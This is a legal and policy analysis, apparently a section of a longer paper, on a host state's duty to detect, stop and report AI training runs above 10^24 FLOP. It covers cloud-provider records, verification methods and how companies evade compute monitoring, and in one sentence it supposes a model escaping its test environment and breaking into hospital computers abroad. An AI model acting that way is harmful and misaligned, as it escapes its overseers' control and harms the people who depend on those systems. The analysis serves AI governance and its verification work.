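The voluntary norm in the UN experts' 2021 report on cyber operations applies to a state that is "aware or has been notified in good faith" of a wrongful act on its territory (paragraphs 29 and 30, as quoted by UNIDIR). On that reading, notice is an alternative to awareness, so a government that receives a good-faith warning cannot justify inaction by saying it was not yet convinced. States are not expected to monitor everything that happens on their networks.

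The passage does not say that a state must act on what it should have known, but many governments do. Of the 16 states that accept a binding duty in cyberspace, nine expressly include constructive knowledge in the positions that CCDCOE has collected: Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden and Switzerland. The African Union also includes it. New Zealand wrote in 2020 that any binding duty should require actual knowledge.

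Norway gives the most practical explanation. In its view, a state should have known what it would have discovered "in the normal course of events". A state is therefore more likely to be at fault for missing an attack that used familiar, easily detected malware than one that used new, sophisticated software. Similarly, A would find it harder to explain why it missed a training run that the company had discussed openly with the local electricity supplier than one it had split among a dozen fake customers.

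Governments also disagree about how far ignorance excuses a state with few resources. Canada would probably not expect a state with limited technical means to respond to an operation it had failed to detect. Austria thinks every state must have minimum government infrastructure and capacity for dealing with cyber activities. The African Union would look at each state's information, institutions, technical ability and money. Ireland, which accepts constructive knowledge, admits there is "a lack of shared understanding" about when such knowledge is enough.

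The comparison with cyberattacks supports A in some ways and C in others. Dias and Coco, in *Cyber due diligence in international law*, describe how attackers hide the origin of an operation by rerouting it or using private networks. A remote customer can hide its identity the same way. But the chips stay in one building for 58 days, while an attack may pass through a country's networks in seconds. A government that cannot reasonably inspect all its internet traffic might still be able to visit its large data centers.

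The ILC has not yet decided what a state ought to know. In the July 2026 debate, Oyarzábal asked for a "more robust analysis" of the question. He pointed out that due diligence has historically required states to identify risks with the vigilance of a good government, as well as to respond to actual notice. He also said that "technological capability raises the objective threshold of what a State should know".

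It is not clear whose capability Oyarzábal meant. If he meant that of the state concerned, a poor host would have a lower standard to meet, but so would a rich one that chose not to buy the necessary equipment. If he meant what states in general can do, A might be at fault for failing to use a method that had become common elsewhere. He also wanted the Commission to consider each state's ability and the help it could get from others, which suggests that he would not apply the same standard everywhere.

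### Do general warnings about AI count?

Scientists, companies and other governments have all warned about advanced AI, so a government in 2026 can hardly say it had no warning. C might argue that A therefore knew of a serious risk, and that the Bosnian Genocide judgment requires nothing more.

This argument is mistaken because an activity can be dangerous without any particular company being likely to break a rule. The evidence against Belgrade included its general awareness of ethnic hatred, but the court also relied on the occupation of one town and on what specific people had said about it. A report that large models might escape human control is not evidence that the customer in A's data center is training one, or that the run will exceed 10^24 FLOP. If general warnings were enough, every host would count as knowing about every run, and the knowledge requirement would be pointless.

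Warnings are more useful when they are more specific. If an international inspectorate reports that companies from State B are renting chips abroad to avoid the limit, A still does not know about the run in the example, but it has a reason to look more closely at customers from B. That reason is much stronger if the inspectorate has already caught the company behind the run breaking the limit elsewhere.

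In the financing judgment, the court said that a UN body's earlier description of a group as terrorist could help show that the group's donors knew how it would use their money, but that one state's description was not enough on its own (paragraph 64). By rough analogy, a finding by the inspectorate should count for more than C's own blacklist.

General warnings matter more to A's duty to prepare. They may oblige A to require impact assessments or make cloud providers report large customers, long before any official suspects a particular training run. If A made no such rules, C would do better to complain about that, and would not need to claim that A knew about this company.

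### Five versions of the example

The results below assume that A has a duty of care for training runs above 10^24 FLOP, under either customary international law or an agreement it has joined. Without such a duty, A would not be responsible, whatever it knew.

| What A has | What A must do about this run | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No information beyond the building permit and electricity contract | Nothing yet | High |
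| Unusual power use and a shell company as the customer | Possibly ask the provider what the customer is doing | Low |
| A press report naming the company and the data center | Probably investigate, but not suspend the run on this basis alone | Moderate |
| A detailed notice from another state | Investigate; suspend the run if the notice gives good grounds to expect a violation | High for investigating, moderate for suspending |
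| An official who knows about the run and its planned size | Act to stop the run | High if the matter is part of the official's job, lower otherwise |

If A had no information, Corfu Channel and Nicaragua both protect it. C would have to argue that A should have known, and identify something that a reasonably careful government would have noticed. Showing that inspectors could have visited the building is probably not enough if they had no reason to choose it over any other.

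If A has joined the draft agreement, it could still have breached its duties to register clusters and report large runs in advance, which apply regardless of what it knew.

**Unusual power use and a shell company.** Suppose the data center's electricity use has doubled and now stays constant day and night. The customer is a company formed six weeks ago, with one director and no employees. Neither is unlawful, and both have innocent explanations. A new customer may be serving a popular product, and businesses often set up a separate company for a single project.

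The two facts may also never reach the same person, because the electricity supplier knows about the power and the companies registry knows about the director. If the supplier is a private business, its knowledge is not automatically A's. If the state owns it, C can argue that a well-run government would have combined the information. The "should normally have learned" test allows that argument, but no court has applied it to facts this ordinary. A cautious ministry would telephone the cloud provider whether or not the law required it. Technical signs that the chips were being used for training would strengthen the case for a duty to ask.

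Suppose a newspaper reports, citing two unnamed former employees, that the company is using 2×10^24 FLOP to train a model at this data center. In the Nicaragua case, the court did not accept press reports as proof of facts, although it allowed them to support other evidence (paragraph 143). It gave no weight to statements that newspapers had attributed to unidentified diplomats (paragraph 146).

But those remarks concerned what a judge may rely on to decide a case. A ministry deciding whether to make inquiries does not need the same quality of evidence. In the financing case, the court said that credible information from any source could trigger the duty to investigate. A can quickly check a report that names the company, the site and the size of the run, but a rumor that "somebody" is breaking the limit is too vague to check.

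The newspaper report alone would probably not oblige A to suspend the run. Ukraine had also relied on widely reported fundraising for the armed groups, but the court still found that Russia had no duty to freeze the money. The answer might change if the newspaper had published a copy of the company's training plan, or if A already knew about the unusual power use and the shell company.

Suppose C sends A a detailed diplomatic note on the ninth day. In it, C names the company and the data center, gives the rental dates, and explains how its experts estimated the run's planned size. By then the company has performed about 3.1×10^23 operations, and A has roughly three weeks before the run passes the limit.

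A would almost certainly have to investigate. The note is at least as specific as the Ukrainian notes of August 2014, and notice is the one trigger that even skeptical governments, such as the United States, tend to recognize. Japan expects a state to act on a "credible notification", at least when that state supports the suspects. In Austria's example, a government violates its duty when it receives notice of a ransomware attack from its territory, rejects the allegation and refuses to investigate.

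Whether A must also suspend the run depends on how good C's estimate is. If the note identifies the customer but offers no basis for the figure of 2×10^24, it has the same kind of gap as Ukraine's notes, and A may need to investigate before suspending the run. But A could not wait indefinitely for C to send more evidence when its own inspectors could ask the cloud provider for the rental contract. Once they had the contract and knew the chips were working on a single run, A would have reasonable grounds to expect a violation.

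A would also be unwise to leave the note unanswered. In the Armed Activities case, Uganda had protested to the Congolese government about attacks on its embassy and diplomats. The International Court of Justice noted in particular that the government had not rejected the accusation at the time (paragraph 335). Silence could later help C persuade a court, though it does not amount to an admission.

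Suppose an inspector from A's technology ministry sees the training plan on the twelfth day and tells nobody. The minister's ignorance is unlikely to help A, because the Articles on State Responsibility attribute the conduct of officials of any rank to the state. The Articles contain no separate rule on whose knowledge counts as the state's, but in the Bosnian Genocide case the court asked whether the state's "organs" were aware of what was happening, which does not limit the question to the head of government.

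Whether A knew about a prohibited run depends partly on the job of the person who learned of it. A's data center inspectors are supposed to recognize such a run and report it. A professor at a state university who hears about the run from a friend at the company has no such role, and it would be a stretch to say that A knew. People such as tax officers fall in between, because they work for the government but might see the rental contract without understanding it.

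If the company had bribed the inspector to keep quiet, A would probably still be responsible for the inspector's failure to report. Under Article 7 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The company would have paid the bribe because of the inspector's position, which would weaken any argument by A that the inspector had stopped acting as an official and was working for the company.

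### Deliberate ignorance

A rule that depends on knowledge gives governments a reason not to learn too much. State A could earn money from foreign customers, keep its inspectors away from data centers and later say truthfully that it did not know what was happening there. This danger is greatest under the actual-knowledge standard that New Zealand preferred. Courts in several countries treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge in criminal cases. State C could ask an international court to do the same, but the ICJ did not adopt such a rule in any of these four cases.

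Constructive knowledge mostly removes the advantage of staying ignorant. If A would normally have learned of a serious risk, it does not matter that its officials preferred not to know. C would still have to show what they would have found, which is easiest when A received a specific warning and refused to follow it up, as in Austria's ransomware example. There, the government violates its duty by refusing to investigate, and the victim does not have to prove that government officials secretly believed the allegation.

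A government that has arranged not to receive warnings is a harder case. Suppose A repeals a law that required cloud providers to identify large customers, and its internal papers show that ministers wanted to avoid "unhelpful information" about foreign training runs. The papers would be strong evidence that A had failed to take care. But they would not establish that A should have known about this particular run, since reports under the old law might not have revealed it. C would do better to complain that A had dismantled its means of supervision, if A's duty of care included maintaining them.

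A government that never had such a law is in a different position. It may lack money or engineers, or may not have thought about the problem. Treating every gap in its information as deliberate would come close to requiring it to monitor everything, a requirement that the UN experts and most governments that have addressed the question reject. A court would have to consider why A did not know, what it would have taken to obtain the information, and whether A ignored offers of help.

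A small change to the draft agreement could reduce the problem. If the duty to halt a run that a party "discovers" also covered a run that the party "should reasonably have discovered", A could no longer avoid the duty by refusing to look. The parties could also require an investigation within a fixed time, such as seven days, after any credible notice from another party. In the example, a notice on the ninth day would then give A until the sixteenth day to find out what the company was doing, about two weeks before the run passed 10^24 FLOP.

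## What a host state can find out about computing on its territory

Whether State A should have known about a training run depends on what a careful government in its position could have found out. Electricity companies, customs offices and cloud providers hold some evidence. Most of it concerns the machines, which are large, expensive and easy to count. But a limit of 10^24 FLOP applies to how much computation the machines perform, and there are far fewer records of that.

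### A small cluster and a large one

The example of the 1,000 rented chips is near the small end of the problem. A much larger run might use 5×10^26 FLOP on 100,000 of the same chips:

100,000 chips × 990 trillion operations per second × 40% = 3.96×10^19 operations per second

5×10^26 ÷ 3.96×10^19 ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or about 146 days

An H100 chip draws up to about 700 watts. A cluster of 1,000 needs roughly 1 to 1.5 megawatts, including the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling, which is about as much as 1,000 American homes use on average. A cluster of 100,000 needs well over 100 megawatts, and its chips would cost about $3.1 billion at roughly $31,000 each.

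The larger cluster is much easier to find but leaves A far less time. It would pass 10^24 FLOP about seven hours after training began, while the smaller one would take until the thirtieth day. A would therefore have to learn what the larger cluster was for before anyone switched it on. A would usually have time to do this, because a site of that size takes many months to build and connect to the grid.

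### Power and planning records

A developer normally needs planning permission and a grid connection to build a data center, and the applications state how much power the site will need. Governments can add these figures up. Malaysia's trade minister told reporters in November 2026 that the country had 117 data centers with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, or about 200 megawatts each on average (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). The larger cluster would use at least half the power of a site that size, and the smaller one less than 1%. The electricity company might see only the total for the building.

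*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that the European Union requires reports from data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing capacity. Even the smaller cluster exceeds that threshold. But operators report only once a year, so a 58-day run could end long before its electricity use was reported, and the report would include that use only in the site's total.

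### Import and location registers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers. Tracking chips may be easier because few companies make advanced ones, while developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites, so no single site has to look suspicious.

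A government could immediately send inspectors to count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Future chips might make their location verifiable by answering signals from servers around the world, since the delay before a reply limits how far away a chip can be. This would fail if someone extracted the secret key that identifies the chip, because another device could then answer in its place.

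Smuggled chips do not appear in registers. In 2025 Singapore's government said that servers that may have contained Nvidia chips had gone from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, and that it did not know their final destination (Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports*, 2025). Even a complete register, like the one in the draft agreement, would not list the customers.

### What the cloud provider knows

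The cloud provider has much better information. Heim and colleagues used interviews and published privacy policies to work out what providers already record:

| Record | What it shows | How a customer might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, internet address | Who is renting | False details or a shell company |
| Bills | How many chips of which type, and for how long | Very hard to alter, but the customer can divide the work among providers |
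| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the work looks like training | Changing the software, probably at some cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | A closer estimate of the number of operations | The same |
| Code and training data | What the customer is actually doing | Usually unnecessary, because providers normally cannot see this |

Banks already check risky customers in detail, including who ultimately owns a company, and cloud providers could do the same. At $2 per chip per hour, the larger run would cost about $700 million in rent, and no provider would accept that much business from an unknown customer. The smaller run would cost $2.8 million, which a plausible shell company might spend without attracting much attention.

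A provider can also use bills to calculate the most computing a customer could have done, by multiplying the chips' top speed by the rental time. For 1,000 H100s, that maximum reaches the limit of 10^24 FLOP after 11.7 days. If a rental was shorter, the provider knows the customer stayed below the limit, unless the customer was also renting elsewhere. For a longer rental, the provider would need to know how the customer used the chips. With 100,000 chips, the maximum reaches the limit in under three hours, so the provider could rule out almost no rentals of that size from bills alone.

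Splitting the work among providers weakens this method, much as splitting it among countries would mislead each host. No single provider could add the parts together, but A's government could if all its providers reported in the same format.

### Training or answering questions

Once a company has finished training a model, it can use the same chips to run the model for customers, which is called inference. The building, the hardware and often the electricity bill look the same as they did during training, but the chips work together differently.

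In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to have a recognizable pattern, with tens of thousands of chips working at a fairly constant rate, exchanging data with each other in regular ways, and sending little traffic to the outside internet. A model serving the public, by contrast, sends out answers all day, and demand for it usually rises and falls.

This pattern best fits the early stage of training, when a model learns from a fixed collection of data. Later training, in which developers reward the model for doing tasks well, involves a great deal of inference, so a monitor looking for the early-stage pattern could miss it.

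Classifiers, programs that sort computing jobs by type, have done well in research. One group's classifier distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, using data on more than 3,000 jobs. Heim and colleagues doubt that classifiers would do as well in real data centers, because researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also think a 5% error rate may be too high for reporting customers to a regulator. Suppose a country has 1,000 large rentals, ten of which are prohibited runs, and a classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would catch nine or ten of the prohibited runs but also flag about 50 innocent customers, so roughly five out of six flags would be wrong.

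Operators can make their work harder to classify by disguising it. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify work from outside measurements such as power use if a well-resourced state were disguising it. A private company has fewer resources, but it can still add pointless traffic or vary its power use.

### Inspection and two verification studies

An inspector in the data center can count chips, read serial numbers and follow cables, but cannot tell from looking at the servers how many FLOP they have performed. The visit is more useful for reading the rental contract and talking to staff. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical access can often substitute for monitoring technology that does not exist yet.

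One of their more promising ideas is to limit the connections between chips. A data center could arrange its chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow links could carry questions and answers for a finished model, but not the constant exchange of data needed to train one efficiently across many groups. Inspectors could check the arrangement without reading anyone's code. But this arrangement suits a high limit on training compute better than a low one, because a single group of 128 H100s at 40% efficiency could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 228 days.

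*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use added devices, which would read the traffic between chips or measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The first three methods need substantial research before they could resist deliberate evasion, while the last three could provide some assurance with little preparation.

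The study covers thousands of chips running for several months. The larger run falls within that range, but the smaller one, which uses 1,000 chips for less than two months, does not. A limit as low as 10^24 FLOP therefore prohibits some runs that the most detailed verification plan was not designed to find.

Both studies concentrate on governments that want to hide a violation. In the example, the company is hiding the run, and A can order the cloud provider to show its records. Such a government can reasonably be expected to notice and report a violation sooner than an international body. It already has the permits and company records, and its officials can question the provider the same day, while foreign inspectors may have only periodic declarations. But A also earns money from the customer and may prefer not to ask. The expectation that hosts will notice first is sound as a claim about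 their ability, which helps State C argue that A should have known.

### The rules in force now

Heim and colleagues wrote their paper around a 2023 American executive order that would have required cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the paper is now a better guide to what providers can do than to what the law requires.

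The United States has since dealt with foreign customers through export controls. A rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on November 19, 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

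The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which for an H100 is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the 16 bits in each number:

990 × 16 = 15,840 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 760 chips

If the company in the example were headquartered in China, the 1,000 chips would exceed the threshold. The rule also adds together data centers that share their work over a network, so splitting a cluster is less useful for staying under the threshold.

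This test depends on the number of chips and the customer's nationality, both of which a provider can find out. Applying it doesn't require counting operations or telling training from inference. The disadvantage is that it treats a customer running an online shop the same as one training a model. A treaty could use a similar threshold to decide which customers to examine more closely, and keep the FLOP limit for deciding whether any of them broke the rules.

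The American rule imposes duties on companies, and the license applications go to the US government. A host government might therefore know less about the data centers on its territory than the United States does, unless it asks for the same information.

### Does better detection raise the legal standard?

Supporters of a demanding duty argue that the more a state is able to find out, the more it should have known. Both the seabed tribunal and Oyarzábal linked what is expected of a state to technology. On this argument, a state loses an excuse for not knowing whenever a detection tool passes from research into ordinary use. If most cloud providers can automatically recognize a large training run five years from now, for example, a government that had never asked for the results could no longer say that such runs were undetectable.

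A state may have good reasons not to use every tool available. Detailed measurements of a customer's chips could expose something about its data, and the customers include hospitals and banks as well as AI companies. A developer's code may be worth far more than the rent the developer pays, and an official could leak that code to a local rival. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could compromise sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. Cost is also a concern, since the roughly $140,000 in tax that A might collect from the run in the example would barely pay for one engineer who understood the measurements.

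These objections are persuasive against reading code and training data, but weak against checking customer names and billing records, which providers already keep to get paid. A court would probably be right to raise the standard in stages. It could already expect a state with a large data center industry to be able to find out who rents thousands of chips and for how long. It should not expect automatic classification until the method works outside the laboratory, or special chips until manufacturers have made them secure.

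Technology may also weaken the objection about trade secrets. Engineers are developing "confidential computing", in which protected hardware could let a customer prove facts about its work, such as the number of operations, without revealing the code. If this became cheap and reliable, A would have much less reason to refuse to check.

### Malaysia's rented servers

Malaysia has already had to answer questions about foreign engineers using its data centers. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers had flown there in March with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips and take the models home. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia investigates Chinese use of Nvidia-powered servers in the country* reports that there were four engineers, each carrying tens of terabytes, and 300 rented servers. If each server held eight H100s, as is common, the cluster could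 reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days.

Malaysia's trade ministry responded on June 18 that it was checking with other agencies whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. It added that servers with Nvidia's AI chips were not controlled under the country's Strategic Trade Act, and that data centers could make their own commercial decisions within the law (The Vibes, *Zero tolerance*, 2025). It also offered to help other governments monitor trade in goods under their export controls. China's foreign ministry said it required Chinese companies to obey local laws, and objected to anyone pressing other countries to restrict cooperation with China (Fortune).

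A month later, Malaysia began requiring permits for American AI chips. The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) reports that companies must also give at least 30 days' notice if they know, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone could misuse an item. But Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that the permits cover exporting the chips or moving them through the country. The engineers did not need to move any chips, because they brought data in and planned to take a model out.

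In November 2026, the *New York Times* reported that a Malaysian company, Speedmatrix, had operated Nvidia chips in the state of Johor on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba (Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had no plans to investigate. If the company had bought the chips for its own use in data centers, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" (Reuters (2026), in *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*). He was considering a law requiring companies planning data centers to disclose the operators, the locations and the number of chips they were bringing in.

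On November 24 the United States put Speedmatrix, its Singapore-based parent Megaspeed and five related entities on a trade blacklist. Mustaffa reports that Malaysia's trade ministry then had the investment authority tell data center operators not to host or serve any of the seven. Megaspeed had said it took its duties under American export law extremely seriously.

These events did not put Malaysia in breach of an international limit on training, because no such limit existed and American export controls are not a treaty. But they are evidence of what a host can know. In both cases newspapers described the arrangement before the government did, and the ministry seems to have lacked legal powers more than technology. The cloud provider could have named the customer at any time if a law had required it to. If State A had a duty to prevent prohibited runs, such a gap in its law would be a weak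 defence, as it was for Britain over the Alabama.

The law Malaysia is considering would give the government only some of the information it lacks. As the minister described it, the law would let the government find out where the chips are and who operates them. In the Johor case, the government would probably have identified Speedmatrix but not Alibaba.

### Data embassies

A host state could also agree in advance not to inspect a computing facility. A "data embassy" is a facility in one country that holds another country's data under the other country's law. Estonia has kept copies of government records in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement that bars Luxembourg's officials from entering the facility without permission. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets foreign law apply to approved cloud facilities, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and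 Bain white paper*.

Saudi Arabia proposed to extend the idea to commercial computing. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025, with three kinds of hub, which Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) sets out:

- A private hub would be for the sole use of a foreign government and entirely under that country's law, through an agreement between the two states.
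- An extended hub would belong to an operator serving itself or its subscribers, also under foreign law and a bilateral agreement.
- In a virtual hub, a Saudi provider would host customers' content under the law of an approved foreign state, without necessarily needing a bilateral agreement.

In a virtual hub, the foreign state's authorities would have the powers to oversee and investigate customers' content (Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law*). That content would include the code, data and model that largely make up a training run. Saudi officials would still know about the building, the electricity and probably the chips, but would have to rely on a foreign regulator to learn whether the customer was training a model.

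The proposal has not been enacted, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, an undated guide by the law firm CMS that was online in May 2026.

State A probably could not use such an arrangement with State B as a defense against State C. An agreement between A and B cannot take away rights that C already has, and a state cannot rely on its own law to excuse a breach. Zaire was not held responsible for rebels in remote areas it could not control, but A would have given up its access voluntarily, in return for business.

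A's best answer is that it passed supervision to a government better placed to do it, rather than abandoning it. Human rights law offers some support for this. In a 1999 case about workers at the European Space Agency, the European Court of Human Rights said that states do not escape their duties by giving an organization powers and immunities. It still accepted the agency's immunity, partly because the workers had another way to pursue their complaint. By analogy, A could leave inspection of the hub to B if B actually inspected it and told A what it found. If B had no AI regulator, or had an interest in the training run, the arrangement would look much more like deliberate ignorance on A's part.

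The Saudi draft would leave the host some control. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that nothing in it would prejudice the kingdom's security or sovereignty, and that the government could end a hub arrangement. With these powers, the host could threaten to close the hub unless it got an answer, so it would be harder for it to claim that it had no means of finding out. But the law's protections would continue for at least 120 days after termination so that customers could move their data. If they also kept the host's inspectors out during that time, a developer could complete the 58-day run twice, or about four-fifths of the larger run, before an inspection.

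## What the host state must do to prevent, stop and report a run

Even if State A owes other states a duty of care over large training runs, under custom or the training agreement, nobody has written a binding list of what it must do. Dias and Coco surveyed how states deal with harmful cyber operations, but offer the resulting measures only as guidelines, because governments have wide discretion in how they meet a duty of diligence. Their rule of thumb is that the easier a measure is to take, the more other states can expect it. Any state can pass laws and investigate crimes, but many cannot afford sophisticated monitoring.

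The discretion has limits. In its 2025 climate opinion, the ICJ said that diligence requires a national system of legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement, with enough vigilance to make it work (paragraph 281). The International Law Commission's 2001 prevention articles set out more detailed steps. These articles probably do not cover AI training, and the Commission's status page, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015), lists no treaty based on them. They are a useful model for a data center but are not binding.

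### Before any run

A must first find out which activities are dangerous. The International Law Commission treats this as a continuing duty, so listing hazardous industries once is not enough. Article 6 requires a state to make any hazardous activity subject to prior authorization, along with any change that would make a harmless activity hazardous. If large training runs counted as hazardous, a data center that had only hosted websites would need authorization before accepting one. The requirement also applies to existing sites, although their operators may get time to comply.

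Article 7 requires a risk assessment before the state authorizes anything. The operator normally writes it, but A must designate an authority to evaluate it, and A accepts responsibility for that authority's conclusions. For private businesses, A must set up a suitable regulatory framework and apply it. A does not have to run the data center or supervise every job.

A state can be at fault for weak regulation even if no official did anything wrong on the day of an accident. In 1986 a fire at a Sandoz warehouse near Basel washed chemicals into the Rhine. The International Law Commission records that Switzerland acknowledged responsibility for a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

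For computing, the obvious way to build such a framework is through cloud providers. Julian Luo's *From Compute to Coercion* (2026), a conference abstract, proposes that states require providers to identify customers, preserve records, report defined kinds of high-risk activity and suspend access in particular cases. The burden on a provider would depend on the likely harm, what the provider knows, and how much control it has over the equipment and the customer. The state owes due diligence under international law and uses its own legislation to make providers help; Luo does not claim that providers owe it too.

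Luo designed the framework to address influence campaigns, cyber operations and surveillance that harm other states without clearly breaking existing rules, so it would need some adaptation to enforce a FLOP limit. No general rule of international law yet requires states to make cloud providers identify their customers. State A could use another method that worked as well, but it is hard to think of a cheaper one.

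In the example of the 1,000 rented chips, a short law would be enough:

- Providers must verify the identity of anyone renting more than 500 advanced chips, and report the rental within three days.
- They must keep contracts, bills and usage logs for two years.
- A named authority may demand these records, enter the building and order a provider to suspend a customer.
- Other governments can reach that authority at any hour.

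The numbers are illustrative. The third item matters most, because officials can quickly fill many of the other gaps with a telephone call, but they cannot give themselves a power of entry.

### When officials suspect a run

Article 11 of the prevention articles is a good template for this stage. It covers a state, here State C, that has received no notification but has reasonable grounds to believe that an activity elsewhere puts it at risk. C can ask A to reconsider whether it should notify C, and must send a documented explanation of its grounds. The International Law Commission wanted more than "a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". If A still sees no need to notify C, it must say so within a reasonable time and document its reasons. C can then demand prompt consultations. During the consultations, if C asks, A must take feasible steps to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend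 the activity for a reasonable period.

This procedure would stop A from replying in one sentence that it had found nothing. But the Commission wrote it for projects such as dams and factories, where a few months of consultation do little harm. A training run may be over before consultations begin.

A should therefore begin by ordering the provider to preserve its records. No international rule specifically mentions server logs, but a duty to investigate would achieve little if the evidence could be lost during the investigation. Preserving logs barely burdens the provider and does not interrupt the customer, so A should need very little evidence before ordering it. Officials can then read the contract and question the provider, and inspect the site if the answers are inconsistent.

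C has to help too. Article 12 requires states to exchange information relevant to prevention while an activity is under way, and according to the commentary, the threatened state should share any useful information it has. If C kept its estimate of the run's size to itself, it would have little basis for complaining that A took a week to reach the same figure.

### When officials know

A must stop a run once it knows the run will exceed the limit. Under Article 6, the state must act when an operator breaks the terms of its authorization, and must withdraw the authorization if necessary. Suspending the customer's access is usually the best first step, because A can restore it if the customer turns out to be innocent.

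Suspension alone may not be enough, because the company could resume the run abroad from its saved files. State A should also order the provider not to move those files, and warn other states that the company may already have sent copies abroad. In a loose parallel, the prevention articles require states to keep sharing information after an activity ends if it leaves behind something dangerous. The International Law Commission gives nuclear waste as the example. A partly trained model may be harmless in itself, but someone else could continue training it.

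Even for a host that clearly owes a duty of care, some of these steps have much better legal support than others:

| Step | Main support | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Pass laws and create an authority to enforce them | The ICJ's climate opinion; the Alabama award | Settled as part of diligence |
| Assess the risk before authorizing an activity | Pulp Mills; Article 7 | Settled for environmental harm; an analogy for computing |
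| Make providers identify customers and keep records | Luo's framework | A proposal |
| Investigate a credible notice | The ICJ's judgment on terrorist financing | Firm under that treaty; probably part of any real duty to prevent |
| Suspend an activity during consultations | Article 11 | A model rule that leaves much to judgment |
| Stop a run known to break the limit | The duty to prevent | Firm, if that duty covers training |
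| Warn others of a known danger | Corfu Channel; Article 17 | Firm for a danger to life; doubtful for a breach of the limit alone |

### Reporting as a separate duty

A state can do everything possible to prevent a run and still break the law by failing to notify others of it. Albania was at fault for not warning the British ships, and Uruguay for not informing the river commission. The United Nations text of the climate opinion repeats that states may be held responsible separately for the procedural and substantive parts of prevention (paragraph 289).

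The prevention articles contain two reporting duties. The first, in Article 8, applies before a project starts. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the host state must notify the states likely to be affected and send them the technical information behind the assessment. It must then wait up to six months for their response before deciding whether to authorize the activity. The notified states cannot veto the activity, but they can object while the host state can still change the plans.

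Six months is about three times as long as the run in the example. If every large run had to wait that long, companies would have a strong reason to train in a country without the rule, so a training agreement would need a shorter period, perhaps two or three weeks. The customary duty may also be narrower than Article 8. The ICJ said only that diligence "sometimes" implies a duty to notify and consult, where a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and the states need to consult to decide how to prevent it (paragraph 299).

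Under Article 17, A must notify the states likely to be affected by an emergency "without delay", meaning immediately after it learns of the emergency. It must use the fastest means it has and give those states all relevant and available information. An emergency can be foreseen, and human conduct can cause it.

A model that has escaped from its test environment and is breaking into hospital computers abroad is probably an emergency in this sense, but a run that passes 10^24 FLOP probably is not, because nothing sudden has happened to anyone. A training agreement could remove the doubt by making a breach of the limit itself the trigger, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does by requiring a party to report and halt any run it discovers.

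### The nuclear precedent

Governments have already agreed on a system for reporting nuclear accidents quickly. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, the Soviet Union announced nothing until the evening of April 28, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted the treaty reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It came into force a month later and has 136 parties, including four international organizations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

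The convention covers accidents at private as well as government facilities under a party's jurisdiction or control. The duty to notify begins when radioactive material escapes, or is likely to, and may cross a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. The party must "forthwith notify" the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and, directly or through the agency, the states that may be affected. It must first report the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident, then promptly provide details such as the cause, the amount released and the weather forecast.

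The state need only send the data it has at the time, and adds more later. This is sensible because a government that waits for complete data will warn its neighbors too late. Each party must also name a contact point that is available at all times.

An AI version could work similarly. A's first message would give the location, the number of chips, the start date and the estimated size of the run. The customer's identity and the state of the saved files could follow a day later. But a government that hides a nuclear accident will probably be found out, because radiation eventually reaches instruments in other countries. A finished training run leaves no such trace, so A would be disclosing a run that might otherwise stay secret, and the report could also expose A's own poor supervision. The agreement could encourage honesty by stating that a prompt report is not an admission of fault.

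### Secrets

Under Article 14 of the prevention articles, A may withhold information vital to its national security or concerning industrial secrets or intellectual property. Training code and data would often qualify. But A must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can. The International Law Commission mentions a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm as information A could still give. A could leave the company's code out of its report, but would find it hard to justify hiding the run's existence or size.

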